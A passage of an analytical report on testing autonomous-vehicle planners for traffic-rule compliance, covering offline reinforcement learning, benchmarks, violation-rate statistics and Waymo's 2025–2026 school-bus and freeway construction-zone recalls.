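The policy then favors trajectories that the critic overestimates. Suppose ten unfamiliar trajectories are each worth 5 points, and the critic's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 8.1 points, so it will usually beat a familiar trajectory worth 7. In a simulator, trying the unfamiliar trajectory would reveal the error, but offline the inflated estimate enters the critic's next training target and spreads to earlier states.

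### Keeping the planner close to its data

In October 2026, Selim and colleagues published the Interaction-Constrained Drive Policy (ICDP), which trains five critics and rates each trajectory by the average of their estimates minus the standard deviation. An unfamiliar trajectory with an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 3 is rated 3, so it ranks below a familiar one with an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 0.5, which is rated 4.5.

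Like earlier methods, ICDP also penalises trajectories that differ from the recorded driving. But a trajectory can be common in itself and still be wrong for the traffic around it. Driving straight on at 50 km/h is common, and so is a van pulling out of a driveway, but the recordings rarely contain both together because drivers brake for the van. ICDP measures this mismatch as

Δ = log [ p(others' movements | recorded path) / p(others' movements | proposed path) ]

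If the van's movement is 20 times as likely when the car brakes as when it holds its speed, Δ is ln 20, or about 3. Training subtracts a penalty when Δ exceeds a threshold. To estimate Δ, the researchers train two classifiers to distinguish the car's recorded paths from proposed ones. One uses both the path and the surrounding traffic, and the other uses only the path. The difference between their scores isolates the mismatch between the proposed path and the traffic.

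They compared ICDP with behaviour cloning and with offline reinforcement learning without the interaction penalty, using the same network and data. In each pair of nuPlan scores below, the other vehicles replay their recorded paths in the first and react to the car in the second:

| Training | Val14 | Hard scenarios | Random scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 89.8 / 82.4 | 78.4 / 68.2 | 92.0 / 82.7 |
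| Offline reinforcement learning | 89.4 / 83.4 | 78.8 / 70.1 | 90.7 / 83.0 |
| ICDP | 91.3 / 84.3 | 78.3 / 72.9 | 93.3 / 86.3 |

ICDP scored highest in five of the six tests. Its gains over plain offline learning were clearest in reactive traffic on the hard and random scenarios. On Val14, the gain is smaller than the variation between successive versions of the network during training, and ICDP still scores well below the hand-written PDM-Closed, which reaches 92 in reactive traffic.

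On interPlan's rarer situations, ICDP scored 62.7 overall, and the next best planner, Flow Planner, scored 61.8. ICDP did better than Flow Planner when pedestrians crossed the road unexpectedly (51.1 against 43.6) but much worse at edging round an obstacle (51.8 against 73.0), a weakness not visible in the overall score. The researchers also used ICDP to drive a full-size truck on a snow-covered test track, but they call the results "qualitative evidence" and give no failure rates.

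These results don't show that ICDP obeys traffic rules, because neither its reward nor the nuPlan score has a term for traffic lights or signs. Staying close to the data also can't supply examples missing from the data, and it favours whatever the recorded drivers did, including their violations. Developers still have to test each rule in the situations where it applies.

### Listing the situations

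*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) is such a test for traffic signs. It covers 34 signs from the Russian traffic code, each with an automatic checker, in 29 types of scenario on real street layouts from Moscow. Some scenarios offer a short route that a sign forbids and a longer legal one, so a planner that puts progress first will break the rule. A planner passes only if it obeys the sign and reaches its destination, so it can't get a perfect score by staying parked.

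Standard planners passed between 2.9% and 9.0% of the time. One of them, PlanT-2, rose from 5.9% to 72.3% after further training on examples of compliant driving. But the retrained version also had new inputs for the signs, so the improvement doesn't show that the original planner ranked progress above the rules. The original's inputs may not have shown that a sign was there.

To find out why a planner fails, developers can start from a scene that it handles correctly and change one feature at a time. For a car that stops correctly for a school bus, the changes might be:

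| Change to the scene | Likely cause if the car now passes the bus |
|---|---|
| Another vehicle waits behind the car | The planner ranks not blocking others too high |
| The bus stays for three minutes instead of one | The reward penalises waiting too much |
| Low sun shines into the camera | The car doesn't recognise the signals |
| The car arrives from a side street | The rule or the training data has a gap |
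| A remote assistant gives a wrong answer | The fallback trusts the answer too readily |

The Tartu group used the same approach when it removed the stop lines from the policy's observations. With five features and three settings for each, changing one feature at a time takes 11 scenes, compared with 243 for every combination. But this method misses failures that need two changes at once, such as low sun and a vehicle behind. A search is better at finding those.

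### Counting encounters instead of miles

The natural unit for testing a rule is the encounter, which begins when the rule starts to apply and ends when it no longer does. If a car meets a stopped school bus every 10,000 miles and illegally passes 1% of them, it commits one violation per million miles. That rate would fall to zero in the summer holidays, even though the software hadn't changed and the car would still pass 1% of any stopped school buses it met.

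Developers also need a way to find encounters that doesn't depend on the car's own perception. Otherwise, a bus the car never recognised will be missing from both the violations and the encounters.

Suppose the car completes n independent encounters without a violation. If its true violation rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this probability 5%:

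(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

Zero violations in 300 encounters therefore means that the rate is probably below about 1%. At an assumed one encounter per 10,000 miles, 300 encounters take 3 million miles, and any violation raises the requirement:

| Violations observed | Encounters needed for an upper bound of 1% | Miles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 3.0 million |
| 1 | 473 | 4.7 million |
| 2 | 628 | 6.3 million |
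| 3 | 773 | 7.7 million |

Twenty test cars, each driving 150 miles a day, would need almost three years to cover 3 million miles. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) reports that Waymo's fleet was driving about 2 million miles a week in October 2025. At that rate, it would cover the same distance in less than two weeks. But it would also meet 200 buses a week, and at a 1% violation rate it would pass two of them. Lowering the bound on the violation rate to 0.1% takes about 3,000 encounters, or 30 million miles.

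A car must have a violation rate well below the limit to pass such a test reliably. A car with a true rate of 0.5% would complete 300 encounters without a violation only 22% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.1% would do so 74% of the time.

The calculation also assumes that the encounters are independent and resemble those on the road. *TrafficSignBench* has 200 test scenes for each type of scenario, so a planner with no violations in one type would have an upper bound of 1.5% on its violation rate. But the 200 scenes are ten variations on each of 20 street layouts. If the layout alone determined whether the planner obeyed the sign, there would be only 20 independent tests, and the bound would be 14%. And if only 15 of 300 bus encounters began on a side street, the bound for side streets would be 18% even with zero violations.

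### Searching for failures

Random tests waste most of their time on scenes the planner handles easily. In adaptive stress testing, a search program controls the other road users. It gains points when the planner fails and loses points for each unlikely event it uses. If a pedestrian steps into the road with probability 1 in 100, the penalty for that event might be ln 100, or about 4.6 points. The penalty for a failure that needs three such events would be 13.8 points, so the search favours failures that need only one.

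*Map-Agnostic And Interactive Safety-Critical Scenario Generation via Multi-Objective Tree Search* (2026) lists uses of the method from aircraft collision avoidance to simulated driving with learned policies. *Dynasto* (2026) searches for failures by using reinforcement learning to control another vehicle's behavior and an evolutionary algorithm to vary the starting conditions. It looks for failures that are plausible and different from one another, because developers learn little from repeated versions of the same crash.

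Kim, Han and colleagues (2026), in *SafePlanner*, searched for faults in Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu. Its planner consists of written logic that switches between 14 situations, such as following a lane or turning right at a traffic light. The search works as follows:

1. It starts with a route that makes the planner switch from one situation to another.
2. It changes the positions and manoeuvres of the other vehicles and runs each version in a simulator.
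3. It records a fault if the car crashes, gets stuck or fails to complete its route.
4. It scores the versions by how close they came to a fault, keeps the best ones and changes those again.

In 20,635 tests, the search found 520 hazardous behaviours, which the researchers traced to 15 root causes. They repaired four of these causes, and the resulting faults disappeared without obvious side effects. Because the search was designed to find failures, the 2.5% failure rate doesn't estimate how often Apollo fails on the road.

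The tests exercised 84% of the planner's functions but only 63% of its decision branches. They also left out yield signs, and Kim, Han and colleagues explain that simulator maps often lack the annotations such tests need. A neural network has no list of situations to work through, so testers of a learned planner would have to build one from the traffic rules.

None of the three kinds of fault is a traffic violation, so this search would miss a car that ran a red light at an empty junction. *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) counts violations. Its search, EVITA, found more red-light and speeding violations by Apollo than an earlier tool, DoppelTest, did, though its advantage on stop signs was small. The margins of signal temporal logic can guide such a search because they show which cars nearly broke a rule.

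### Repeating the tests after every change

Developers should rerun all the tests after every software change, even if the planner stays the same. Suppose a new prediction model correctly forecasts that a stopped school bus will stay still for eight seconds. The planner may now treat the bus as a parked vehicle and drive round it. Tests of the prediction model alone would show an improvement.

In a simulator, developers can run the old and new versions of a planner on identical scenes and inspect every scene where the result changes. If 12 scenes go from pass to fail and 2 go from fail to pass, chance alone would produce a split this uneven only about 1% of the time. Without matched scenes, developers would need about 2,300 encounters with each version for an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the violation rate from 1% to 2%.

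With repeated testing, a faulty version may eventually pass by luck. If 20 releases each have a true violation rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them gets through 300 fresh encounters without a violation. If developers reuse the same scenes, they may fix the planner's behavior in those scenes without fixing the underlying fault. They should keep some scenes out of training and debugging, and replace them from time to time. Smirnova and colleagues separated their training and test maps before placing any signs.

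### How far to trust simulated traffic

A failure in simulation is worth investigating if the other road users behave plausibly. A clean record in simulation is weaker evidence, because the simulator may lack the conditions that cause failures on the road.

Smirnova and colleagues based the speed and density of their traffic on nuPlan's recordings, but the other vehicles follow the Intelligent Driver Model, so those vehicles are unlikely to reproduce all the ways people push in or let others through. The planners also receive the scene directly, without camera errors. Rowe and colleagues describe a trade-off between speed and realism. Their simulator draws vehicles and pedestrians as boxes and runs 50,000 steps a second, which suits training, but they had to adapt the policy's perception before it could use real camera images.

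Absolute crash rates are harder to trust than comparisons between two versions of a planner. *TeraSim* (2025) tested the planner of Autoware, an open-source driving system, in about 6,000 simulated episodes, with perfect information about traffic lights and surrounding objects. The planner crashed once every 240 miles, which the paper reports as about 2,000 times the human rate of 1.86 crashes per million miles.

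That human figure is almost the same as the US rate of police-reported crashes, so it probably leaves out minor ones. It also seems to count crashes instead of crashed vehicles. As Waymo explains in its crash comparison, a crash often involves several vehicles, so a single car should be compared with the rate of crashed vehicles, which is 3.3 per million miles. This correction alone would reduce the ratio to about 1,300. The remaining gap could come from a poor planner, simulated traffic that is more dangerous than real traffic, or both. Running a planner with a known record on real roads through the same simulator would help to separate these two causes.

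Some rules need more realistic tests than others. Testing whether a planner yields requires simulated road users who react as people do, while testing whether it stops at red lights mostly does not. For either kind of rule, developers can recreate real encounters in the simulator and check that the same software makes the same decisions as it did on the road.

### Waymo's crash record

Real roads avoid the problem of unrealistic traffic, and Waymo has driven enough miles on them for a meaningful comparison with human drivers. Its figures from September 2026 cover 271.3 million driverless miles in five metropolitan areas:

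| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |

The human crash rates come from the same areas and are adjusted for where Waymo drives most and for unreported injury crashes. The largest reductions include those in injury crashes between vehicles at junctions (15, compared with about 404 expected for human drivers over the same distance) and in injury crashes with pedestrians (7, compared with 93).

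An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by US insurers, supports the general result. It examined about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. According to IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo had 68% fewer crashes of the kind that people would normally report to the police than human drivers did, and 81% fewer injury crashes. The overall reduction ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco, except in Austin, where the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers, but the sample was small.

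*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) instead compares the mix of crash types. This doesn't require mileage data, so the comparison can include companies that don't publish it. The mix can't show how often any company's cars crash, but it also suggests fewer junction and single-vehicle crashes.

This is good evidence that Waymo's cars have crashed less often than human drivers on the streets where they operate. Waymo acknowledges that the comparison excludes motorways, covers too few miles to judge deaths separately and combines all software releases. At 2 million miles a week, a new release's first week would make up less than 1% of the total miles. Waymo also says that the comparison isn't meant to establish whether its cars are "safe enough", and that it evaluates each new release separately before deployment.

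The crash figures also exclude violations that hurt nobody. At one encounter per 10,000 miles, Waymo's cars would have met about 27,000 stopped school buses in 271.3 million miles. Suppose they had passed every one, and one pass in 10,000 had injured a child. That would have added about three injury crashes to the roughly 182 that Waymo had, and the reduction compared with human drivers would still round to 82%.

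*Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) separates "global" limits on a vehicle's total risk from "scenario-based" ones. According to *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025), ISO 21448, an international standard for hazards that can arise even when nothing has broken, also calls for evidence about scenarios that nobody has thought of. Waymo's fleet had already driven more than 100 million miles when a media report of one car passing a school bus in Atlanta led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025. Given that mileage and what it had learned from Waymo, NHTSA judged it highly likely that similar incidents had happened before.

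## Passing stopped school buses

In the Atlanta report, a car with no safety operator on board approached a school bus from a side street on the bus's right on 22 September 2025 and stopped. According to NHTSA, it then turned right to clear the bus's front corner, swung left across the front of the bus and drove down the road past its left side. The bus's red lights were flashing, and the car passed both its extended crossing arm at the front and its stop arm on the left. Students were getting off nearby.

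Waymo said the bus's signals were hidden from the car. This explanation is plausible for the moment when the car stopped, because the stop arm was on the far side of the bus and a school bus's flashing lights face forwards and backwards. It is less convincing for the rest of the manoeuvre, when the car crossed in front of the bus and then passed the stop arm. By then, however, the car had no good option, because stopping in front of the bus would have put it where children cross.

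The mistake to prevent was therefore setting off. If Waymo's explanation is right, the car failed to recognise that the rule applied. Developers could add a rule that the car must treat any stopped school bus as loading until it has seen that the signals are off, since even better cameras can't see through a bus.

### An old feature and a new prediction method

NHTSA opened its investigation, PE25013, because of the Atlanta incident, but Waymo's recall in December concerned a fault in how the software ranked its aims. Waymo had designed the software to keep out of the way of "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. Its recall report to NHTSA describes how this could go wrong:

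1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicts what the other road users intend to do.
3. It concludes from this that the car may be blocking the school bus or another priority vehicle.
4. The car sets off to get out of the way, although the bus is still loading or unloading.

The car could therefore drive past a school bus in order to make way for that same bus.

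The feature was older than the fault. Waymo says the behaviour appeared only with the software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. In simplified form, the two parts combined like this:

| | Old prediction method | New prediction method |
|---|---|---|
| Making way ranks above staying stopped | Car stays | Car may set off |
| Staying stopped ranks above making way (the remedy) | Car stays | Car stays |

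The ranking was apparently wrong before August, but it caused no visible harm because the software rarely judged a car waiting for a school bus to be in the way. Waymo could have gone back to the old prediction method, but a later change to the predictions might have brought the fault back. Changing the ranking is a more reliable fix because it should keep Waymo's car stopped even when the prediction is wrong, as long as the car recognises the bus's signals.

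This is why developers should rerun every test after changing one component. A test of the whole system at a stopped school bus could have revealed the fault if the simulated bus and traffic had triggered the wrong conclusion. The recall report doesn't describe what tests Waymo ran before the August release.

Waymo's engineers found the fault in October while analysing "increased rates" of cars passing school buses that had their stop arms out. An increase suggests that cars had sometimes passed buses before, for other reasons, so correcting the ranking would at best remove the increase. The update also contained other improvements for school buses, which might have reduced the remaining violations but make it harder to tell how much of any reduction came from the new ranking.

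### Eight weeks from the first event to the full repair

Most of the dates below come from the recall report:

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September | Waymo deploys the August release widely |
| 22 September | A car slows to 5 mph for a school bus, then drives on before the stop arm retracts |
| 25 September | First of 12 citations that Waymo links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens its investigation |
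| 30 October | Waymo decides to release a fix outside its normal schedule |
| 5 November | Waymo starts updating the cars |
| 14 November | Last of the 12 citations |
| 17 November | Waymo finishes updating the cars |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall report |

Waymo calls the event of 22 September the first known result of the fault. The Atlanta incident happened on the same date, but the recall report doesn't say where its event took place, and the descriptions differ. The car in the recall report slowed to 5 mph, while the Atlanta car stopped. Waymo found its event through its own monitoring, while NHTSA learned of the Atlanta incident from the media. If they are the same event, Waymo has given two explanations for it. The wrong ranking would be the more troubling explanation, because it means the car was already yielding to the bus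 when it set off.

Lawyers for the Austin school district (Austin ISD) told Waymo in a letter of 20 November, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that its cars had illegally passed 19 school buses since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. That average includes several weeks before Waymo had widely deployed the August release, and if all 19 violations came afterwards, the rate was about two a week. In one case, a car passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of the car, while the student was still in the road.

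Waymo began rolling out software updates on 5 November and took almost two weeks to finish. Five of the 19 violations happened after 5 November, when, according to the district, Waymo had written to say the updates were in place. Some of the five may have involved cars that still had the old software, so they are weak evidence that the fix failed.

Later violations are harder to explain this way. The district had counted a 20th citation by 1 December, according to a CBS News report quoted in The Truth About Cars' *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers*. The total had reached 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

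The district had asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until Waymo could guarantee its cars would obey the law. On 24 November, Tanya Topka, the head of NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had stopped or planned to, whether it had a suitable fix and whether it would file a recall (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused to suspend service and said that, since the update, its cars handled stopped school buses better than human drivers did, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

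A pause would have removed more than eight hours of Waymo's service a day, including the rush hours, but it would have worked whatever the cause of the incidents. An update corrects only the faults engineers have found, and the next incident with a public explanation had a different cause.

### The wrong answer in Austin

On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up students on East Oltorf Street in Austin. The road has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no central divider. The weather was clear, and the bus had its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo car was coming the other way.

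NTSB investigators used video to work out what happened next:

1. The Waymo stopped, the first vehicle to do so.
2. Three other vehicles passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth vehicle passed the bus, this time in the lane beside the Waymo.
5. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still out, and the vehicle behind it followed.

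There was no crash. The final error was the fallback's, because the car was correctly stopped until the fallback sent it the wrong answer. But the car had to query the fallback about flashing lights in clear daylight, so its perception or its certainty threshold may also have contributed. If it had recognised the signals with confidence, a correct ranking would have been enough to keep it stopped.

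The question was also poorly designed because it asked two things at once, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. "No" could mean either that it was some other vehicle or that the bus had finished loading. Separate questions would show which point the assistant had got wrong. In its preliminary account, the NTSB doesn't explain why the assistant answered "No" or what images the assistant could see. The bus may have looked inactive because four vehicles had already driven past it, but this is a guess.

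Two days later, a second Waymo passed a school bus on a special-needs route. The NTSB has published no explanation for that incident. When it released its account in March, it had not determined the probable cause of either incident.

NHTSA had started asking about remote assistance before these incidents. In its letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo what criteria the software or a remote assistant uses to decide whether a car may pass a stopped school bus. It also asked for video of any remote assistance during an incident, and how Waymo designs changes to the assistants' interface. Its inquiry therefore covers possible faults outside the car.

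### Most of the incidents came after the fix

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query, RQ26006, which will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, nearly three-quarters of the vehicles Waymo owns, according to *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026). A recall query can lead NHTSA to demand a new or wider recall, but it isn't a finding that the remedy failed.

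In its filing, NHTSA refers to "a large number of reported incidents" and says most of those it identified happened after 17 November 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). The total is confidential. The public part of the filing lists eight citations from the Austin district, but the district's letter lists 19 violations. Bot Mutiny could not explain the difference.

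Most of the incidents came after the fix, but it may still have reduced how often they happened, because the period after it was much longer. Suppose Waymo's cars passed two buses a week in the nine weeks between mid-September and 17 November, and 0.6 a week in the roughly 35 school weeks that followed. That would make 18 incidents before the fix was complete and 21 after it, even though the weekly rate had fallen by 70%.

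The majority does show that passing buses remained a recurring problem. If the ranking had been the only cause and the remedy had worked, the incidents should have stopped by 17 November, apart from a few that people reported late. Waymo's logs could show whether the remedy had failed in some cases or other faults were at work, as on 12 January. For each incident, engineers could check three things:

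- whether the software had detected the bus's signals;
- whether it had concluded that the car was blocking another vehicle;
- whether a remote assistant had given an answer.

If a car detected the signals, determined that it was in the way and set off without requesting guidance, that would be evidence that the remedy had failed. Failure to detect the signals would suggest a recognition problem instead.

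### How Waymo defends its record

Waymo reports that the recalled behaviour caused no collisions, and that the cars' sensors and ability to avoid people worked normally while the cars passed buses. This is reassuring, but the recall report mentions only 13 events, counting the 12 citations and the event of 22 September. If each pass carried the same independent risk of a collision, 13 passes without one would show only that the risk is probably below about 21%. The true risk is surely much lower, but 13 passes are too few to tell how much lower.

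Waymo also compares its cars with human drivers. Before it decided on the recall, its Safety Board reviewed how often people pass school buses illegally. The Austin district reported thousands of violations in the same school year, the vast majority by human drivers, according to School Bus Fleet. On East Oltorf Street, five vehicles besides the Waymo passed the bus.

But those totals can't show who is worse, because Austin has far more human drivers than Waymos. Suppose Waymos committed 25 of the 5,000 violations the district recorded in a year, or 0.5%. They would break the rule five times as often as the average vehicle if they made up 0.1% of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus, but only a quarter as often if they made up 2%. A fair comparison therefore requires knowing how often Waymos meet stopped school buses. NHTSA asked Waymo for this number for each car, but the recall report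 doesn't include it.

Waymo and the school district also disagree about the standard. Waymo claims a better rate than human drivers, while the district asked for a guarantee. If Waymos replace drivers who pass stopped buses more often, children may be safer even though the cars sometimes break the law. That would be a reason to let the cars keep operating, but it would not make the ranking acceptable, because a car that has recognised the bus and stopped can obey the law by staying where it is.

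A human driver's bad habit affects one car, but a software release can spread an error, or a repair, to the whole fleet within weeks. Waymo estimated that 100% of the 3,067 recalled vehicles had the defect.

Waymo's strongest and most recent claim is that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. There were about 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November. At even half a citation a week, Waymo would have received about ten, so a total of zero is unlikely to be luck.

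But Waymo may instead be sending fewer cars past schools at busy times, or the authorities may be issuing fewer citations. Violations can also go uncited, as the 22 September event in Waymo's own recall report did. If the improvement is real, it may come from something Waymo changed after the November update. That would fit with NHTSA's finding that most of the incidents came after the update, because those incidents could have happened mainly between November and March.

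### The likely cause of each incident

The public record supports a cause for some of the incidents:

| Incident | Most likely cause | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Atlanta, 22 September 2025 | Failure to recognise the situation | Waymo's explanation that the signals were hidden |
| First event in the recall report, 22 September | Priority error | Waymo's analysis |
| 12 citations, 25 September to 14 November | Priority error | Waymo's analysis |
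| At least 7 of the 19 violations in the Austin district's letter | Unknown | No public explanation |
| Austin, 12 January 2026 | Wrong answer from the fallback | NTSB's preliminary account |
| Austin, 14 January 2026 | Unknown | Still under investigation |
| Other incidents after the update | Unknown | NHTSA's query is open |

Waymo links only 12 citations to the fault, and some of those may have come from outside Austin, so at least seven of the district's 19 violations fall outside that group. Some of these may have had the same cause but not led to a citation. Atlanta schools recorded another six violations, according to Claims Journal, but the public reports don't give their causes.

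None of the incidents clearly resulted from the fourth cause, a missing or badly written rule. The best candidate is Atlanta, where the software may have had no rule for a school bus whose signals it couldn't see. Some of the unexplained incidents may also have this cause. NHTSA asked Waymo whether its approach to school buses varies by location, and the answer could reveal a gap in the rules for a particular state or type of road.

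### Whether training produced the wrong ranking

The public files do not show whether reinforcement learning produced the behaviour. Waymo writes in the recall report that the software "reasoned" that it should proceed, which could describe either a neural network or a few lines of code. The same behaviour could have arisen in at least three ways:

- Engineers wrote a rule about making way for priority vehicles and ranked it too high.
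- A reward in simulation penalised blocking a priority vehicle more than leaving a school bus too early.
- The planner learned from recordings in which human drivers made way for buses, and the new predictions made a loading bus look like one that was waiting to move.

Waymo said it designed the software to include features for making way, which suggests a deliberate choice. That fits the first explanation best, but engineers also design the terms in a reward. The speed of the repair doesn't show which explanation is right either. Waymo found the fault in October and began to deploy the fix on 5 November, which would be enough time to edit a rule and possibly enough to retrain part of a network.

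In its letter to Waymo, NHTSA makes 12 numbered requests, which cover how the cars detect school buses, why each car made its decision and every relevant design change since March 2020. NHTSA does not ask how Waymo trained the planner, although a full answer about causes might include that.

Waymo could test part of the mechanism by replaying a recorded encounter in simulation and changing only the prediction that the car is blocking the bus. If the car then stayed stopped under the old ranking, the prediction must have triggered the move. Investigators would need the code or the training records to find out where the ranking came from.

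## Closed freeways, flooded roads, police signals and red lights

In the school bus recall, Waymo's software gave too much priority to keeping out of other vehicles' way. In the company's first freeway recall, in June 2026, it gave too much priority to avoiding danger. A planner can therefore wrongly put one safety aim above another, even when progress plays no part in the decision.

### Driving between the cones

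The June recall covers all 3,871 Waymo vehicles with the fifth-generation system that could drive on freeways without a human. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo wrote that these cars might enter freeway construction zones and drive through them at speed. It attributed this to "inappropriately prioritizing the avoidance of other freeway hazards", failing to recognise the construction zone, or both.

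| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 April | A car drives past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix |
| 19 April | Cars do the same in Phoenix five more times |
| 20 April | Waymo's field safety committee starts a series of meetings, which lead to temporary limits on freeway driving |
| 18 May | Seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drive between cones into lanes with active construction |
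| 19 May | The committee restricts freeway driving again |
| 8 June | Waymo decides to conduct a recall |
| 16 June | Waymo starts updating the cars |
| 25 June | Waymo starts returning to freeways |
| 29 June | Waymo finishes updating the cars |

Waymo says its cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, it gives both causes without saying which applied to which car. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told The Washington Times (2026) that the car "started freaking out" near a merge. The car could have moved towards the cones to avoid merging traffic, but a passenger can't tell what the software was reacting to.

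A simple case shows how avoiding a hazard can lead a car into a closed lane. Suppose a van merges from the left, and the lane on the right is behind cones. With made-up numbers, the car's options are:

| Option | Collision | Seconds in a closed lane | Seconds missing from a safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake and let the van in | no | 0 | 0.4 |
| Move between the cones | no | 20 | 0 |

If keeping a safe gap ranks above staying out of closed lanes, the car moves between the cones to avoid being slightly too close to a van ahead for a moment. Ranking closed lanes above everything would also be wrong, because a car about to hit the van may have nowhere else to go. Developers can solve this by splitting "avoid hazards" into two rules, with avoiding a collision ranked above staying out of closed lanes and keeping a comfortable gap ranked below it. The car then brakes for the van and enters the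 closed lane only if braking would not prevent a crash.

The cars entered the lane and then kept driving at speed. Waymo's updated software addresses both faults: it recognises construction zones better, ranks them higher relative to other hazards, and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Slowing down helps even when the other two changes fail, because a car braking at 4 m/s² needs about 106 metres to stop from 65 mph but only 22 metres from 30 mph. The software can also slow the car without being certain that it is in a construction zone, although slowing by mistake on an open freeway can also be dangerous.

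Waymo also changed its operations. It now identifies planned closures better, and remote assistants can do more to help a car that has entered a construction zone. Better information about planned closures helps in cases like the Phoenix events, where the roadworks were scheduled in advance, but it helps less when a crew closes a lane at short notice.

The events came in groups, five on one day and seven on another, which is typical of a fleet that shares its software. When one Waymo enters a closed lane, the ones behind it are likely to do the same. An automatic rule could close that stretch of road to the fleet after the first entry, until a person has checked it. On 18 May, this might have kept out some of the other six cars, depending on how far apart they were.

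### Eleven more closed lanes

According to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026), Waymo's cars entered closed freeway lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more times on 9 November. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

The June remedy did not end the problem. The June filing lists 13 events in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and the November recall lists 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. The violation rate per closed lane could still have fallen considerably, because Waymo's fleet had grown by the autumn, freeway driving was restricted for part of the spring, and the June filing mentions "other events" that it doesn't list. Neither filing gives the number of closed lanes that the cars correctly avoided, so they don't establish the rate.

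Waymo attempted a second repair on 6 November, when it updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the recall notice quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed. At October's rate, Waymo would have expected fewer than one such event in three days. The three events show that the update left a serious gap, but they don't prove that it made things worse, because events on the same day may share a single cause.

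An update that reduces exposure keeps cars away from closures Waymo knows about, but when a car meets any other closure, its safety still depends on the planner. If the update removed nine-tenths of encounters with closed lanes, the rest would mostly involve closures that were hard to know about in advance, and the cars might handle those worse than average.

The wording of the stated cause also changed. For November, Wilkins quotes the phrase "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes, with no mention of other hazards. This could mean that Waymo had repaired the ranking in June and that the autumn events came from recognition errors, but it doesn't rule out another priority error, because a car can also fail to avoid a lane it has recognised.

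### California's freeway ban

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November. The restriction applies to Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to MyNewsLA's *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). DMV spokesperson Jonathan Groveman blamed "recurring incursions by its vehicles into active construction zones" and called Waymo's driverless freeway operations an imminent hazard to public safety.

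The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* reports that the DMV cited three entries into construction zones near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, and one attempt by a Waymo to pass a highway patrol car that was conducting a traffic break. During a traffic break, police drive slowly in front of traffic to hold it back, usually because of a hazard ahead. The Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder before police blocked its way, as Rivers describes.

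No public account gives a cause for this manoeuvre. A planner with no rule for traffic breaks might treat the patrol car as a slow vehicle to overtake. A planner with such a rule might fail to recognise the situation, or might rank progress above the rule. Developers can test these explanations by replaying the scene with the car ahead explicitly labelled in the planner's input as conducting a traffic break. If the planner still tries to pass, the cause isn't a failure to recognise the situation.

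Waymo then stopped freeway driving everywhere, although the ban covers only California. It had offered freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles County, Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). This was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had halted the company's freeway rides in California (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

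Austin's school district could only ask Waymo to suspend service near schools, and Waymo refused. The DMV could change the company's permits. The DMV's restriction will stay in place until Waymo corrects the problems, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*.

Taking the cars off freeways prevents these violations whatever causes them, but it moves trips onto city streets, which have more junctions and pedestrians. The ban protects road workers, who stand a few metres from fast traffic and rely on drivers to respect the cones. It is harder to say whether the ban makes Waymo's service safer overall. Waymo's published comparison with human drivers can't be used to tell, because it excludes freeways.

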